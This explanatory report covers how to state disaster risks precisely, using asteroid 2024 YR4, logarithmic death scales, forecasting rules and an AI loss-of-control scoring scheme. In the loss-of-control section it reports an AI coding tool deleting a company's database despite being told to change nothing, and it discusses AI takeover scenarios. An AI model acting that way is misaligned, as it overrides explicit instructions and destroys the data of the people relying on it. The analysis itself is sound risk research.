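The first public notice described the uncertainty well. CNEOS's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 reaches level 3 on the Torino Scale* (2025) gave the date, the estimated width of 40 to 90 metres, the "more than 1%" chance of impact and the almost 99 per cent chance of a miss, and stated that the figures would change from day to day. Smithsonian Magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent* reported that the astronomer Andy Rivkin expected the chance, then 2.3 per cent, to go to zero rather than 100 per cent.

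Some news coverage was easier to misread. Headlines called the asteroid a "city killer", which describes what it could do if it hit a city. The Independent reported that more than 100 million people lived in places the asteroid could hit. That figure covered the whole corridor of possible impact sites, but the asteroid could strike only one of them. Multiplying 100 million by the 3.1 per cent chance of impact would therefore greatly overstate the expected number of deaths.

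The estimated impact risk also changed quickly. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) reported a record 3.1 per cent, but within hours of publication it carried an editors' note that NASA had cut the figure to 1.5 per cent. By the end of the month, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put it at 0.004 per cent.

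Even with a Torino rating of 0, the asteroid could still have hit the Moon in 2032 and thrown debris towards the Earth. The scale has no level for that risk. In February 2026 astronomers observed the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope. They calculated that it would pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon, and ruled out any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026)).

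A government could not have used either scale to work out how many people to evacuate. NASA has a computer model for that, which simulates many possible impacts, calculates the blast, heat and tsunami from each, and counts the people who would be affected. In a hypothetical exercise, NASA (2026) used it to calculate probabilities for different numbers of people affected. The severity of other hazards needs to be stated in the same way, though their probabilities are much harder to calculate.

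### Counting deaths in powers of ten

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson ranked wars by the base-ten logarithm of the number of people killed. A war with a thousand deaths has a magnitude of 3, and one with a million deaths, 6. Any disaster with a known death toll can go on the same scale. The Riyadh aircraft fire would be 2.5, and Covid-19, with 14.9 million excess deaths in its first two years, would be 7.2.

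The scale is simple to check and can show events of very different sizes on one chart, but it barely distinguishes the largest disasters. The hypothetical disaster that kills 7.2 billion of eight billion people has a magnitude of 9.86, and human extinction has a magnitude of 9.90. The same difference in magnitude separates 301 deaths from 334. A second logarithm, for the number of survivors, would make the difference clearer. On that scale, 800 million survivors would score 8.9, 800,000 would score 5.9, and extinction would have no score because zero has no logarithm.

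Averaging magnitudes is also a mistake. If a disaster has an even chance of killing 100 people or a million, its average magnitude is 4, which corresponds to 10,000 deaths, but the expected number of deaths is 500,050.

### Questions with written rules

Forecasters who want to score their predictions have to write down in advance what would count as a yes. The 2022 forecasting tournament set a threshold of 10 per cent of humanity and a period of five years. A complete set of rules would also settle cases that the question's writers might not think of at first.

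Whether a disaster meets a threshold of 10 per cent of humanity dying within five years can depend on whether ordinary deaths count. About 60 million people die each year anyway, which makes 300 million in five years, or nearly 4 per cent of humanity. If these deaths count, a disaster has to kill only about 500 million more people to meet the threshold. If the threshold is instead a 10 per cent fall in the world's population, births count too, and a disaster that killed 800 million people over five years might not meet it.

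The rules also have to name a source for the death toll, since Covid-19 passed 10 million deaths by one count and not by another.

Even with perfect rules, a yes-or-no question covers only one threshold. A forecast that a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of killing at least 800 million people does not specify whether the likely toll is 800 million or everyone. Forecasters can address this by asking about several thresholds to get points on an exceedance curve. Extinction remains a special case because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

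### AI outcomes priced in dollars

The phrase "loss of control" is about as vague as "survivable". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control". When an AI coding tool wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, it arguably met the first definition, but it didn't meet the second because people easily regained control.

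Stix and colleagues wanted a scale that could separate such accidents from disasters. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then tried to place each one on two axes, "severity" and persistence. Their "severity" combines how many people an event affects with how badly, so it includes what this report calls scope. Persistence is how hard it would be to stop the harm from continuing.

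They used economic damage to measure both. Damage of $1 scores 0, damage of $550 trillion scores 100, and the scale between them is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, which scores 71. Events below $1.4 billion, or a score of 62, count only as "deviation". That threshold is an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of national emergencies. Eight of the scenarios are in the middle category, "bounded" loss of control, in which people can eventually contain the damage. The other four end in human extinction and are in the top category, "strict" loss of control.

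Separating severity from persistence is useful, because a cyberattack that is over in an hour differs from one that nobody can stop for ten years, even if both cost $100 billion. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so every scenario gets the same score on each and the graph can't show that difference. They acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but think the two are close enough for these 12 scenarios.

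Money is also a poor measure of the worst outcomes. The top of the scale is $550 trillion, or about $69,000 for each person alive. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at $13.7 million. At that rate, about 40 million deaths would reach the top of the scale, though the figure was meant for small risks to Americans. If the scale counts only lost income and property, a famine among very poor people could score lower than a stock market crash.

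Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment, which they consider too uncertain. A dollar scale would measure it poorly anyway, since an economy run permanently by machines might produce more than today's. Stix and colleagues also give no likelihoods, so a reader can't compare the scenarios as risks.

Stix and colleagues say they could find no numerical definition of "existential catastrophe" in the literature, and they describe their own boundary as illustrative. At least one did exist, the million-year rule for unrecoverable collapse in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and worriers, but few other authors have proposed one. Stix and colleagues suggest that future researchers could measure severity by people's health or wellbeing instead of money.

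### A minimum statement

Other people can check a claim about a disaster only if it states at least seven things: the cause, the period, any condition the speaker assumes, the population, the probabilities of several death tolls, the probability of extinction, and a separate judgement on recovery. The table shows "an engineered pandemic would be survivable" rewritten in this form, with all figures invented.

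| Part | Rewritten claim (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Cause | A virus that someone has deliberately altered to make it deadlier or more contagious |
| Condition | The virus is already spreading in at least ten countries |
| Period | Five years from the first known infection |
| Population | All eight billion people alive at the start, with deaths counted above the number normally expected |
| At least 10 million die | 60% |
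| At least 80 million die | 30% |
| At least 800 million die | 10% |
| At least 4 billion die | 2% |
| Extinction | 0.1% within five years; 0.3% within 200 years, including cases where the survivors die out later |
| Recovery | If at least half of humanity dies but some people live, the survivors will probably have electricity in most homes again within 200 years; low confidence |

The original sentence is true in one sense, because there is a 99.9 per cent chance that somebody survives the five years. Expected deaths range from about 167 million, if each outcome kills as few people as its row allows, to about 668 million, if each kills as many as its row allows. An average person would therefore have a 2 to 8 per cent chance of dying, though a nurse's chance could be much higher.

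All of this assumes that the virus is already spreading. If the speaker also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that such a pandemic will start in the next ten years, the chance that one will start in that time and kill everyone within five years is 0.1 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1 in 20,000. Reporting the 0.1 per cent without stating the assumption would make extinction look twenty times as likely as the speaker believes.

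Before any pandemic happens, other people can check that the probabilities fall as the death tolls rise. Someone who gave extinction a 3 per cent chance but the death of at least half of humanity only 2 per cent would have made a mistake. A virologist who accepted the first four probabilities but put immediate extinction at one in a million would know exactly where she disagreed. If a pandemic did happen, statisticians could count the deaths to see how severe it was.

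The recovery row is the least precise, since electricity in most homes is only one possible sign of a working civilisation. Someone else might choose literacy or elected government. Keeping this judgement separate prevents disagreement about it from affecting the death tolls.

Few people would read the whole table in a news story, so the story could say, "If an engineered virus spread worldwide, humanity would almost certainly survive, but there is a one in ten chance that at least 800 million people would die within five years." These estimates are invented, but with real ones the sentence would be far more informative than the original and about as easy to understand.

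### Are the numbers just guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities, and that putting them in a table makes guesses look like measurements. Hinton called such figures wild guesses in August 2026, as Scribner reported. When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about Hinton's estimate that September, Huang said that it was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college.

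Huang is right that Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent doesn't come from a record of past cases. But people have also used the figure for three different outcomes, a problem that better data would not solve. In Fortune, Hinton gave it as the chance that AIs take over. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades.

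An AI takeover and extinction are different events, and which one an estimate refers to matters more than whether it is 10 or 20 per cent. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would have a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. On his estimate, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of takeover means a 2.5 to 5 per cent chance of extinction by that route.

Hinton replied to Huang in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He said people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This is a good defence of acting on a rough number, since most people would refuse to board at 1 per cent too. But a passenger would still want to know how severe the crash would be, because "crashing" could mean anything from a dented bumper to the deaths of everyone on board.

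An event can be defined exactly even when its probability can't be estimated precisely. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, the event was an impact on the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability rose to 3.1 per cent and then fell to less than a seven-hundredth of that, and everyone could follow the change because the event stayed the same. Similarly, "at least 800 million people die within five years" has a clear meaning even if nobody can estimate how likely it is. A speaker who gives that definition without a probability is still more informative than one who only calls the catastrophe "survivable".

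This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A precise definition can make an accompanying guess look better founded than it is, and readers may remember the number but forget the warning. Speakers can reduce the problem by giving a range, such as 1 to 20 per cent, and explaining its basis. They should also avoid digits they can't justify, because nobody has grounds for distinguishing an extinction risk of 0.13 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

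Some events are hard to define. A death toll is a number, but permanent disempowerment depends on which kinds of human influence matter. A condition such as "for a million years" is precise, but no one could ever check it. For these outcomes, a speaker can at least name signs that people could observe sooner, such as whether humans can still shut down the systems that run their power grids.
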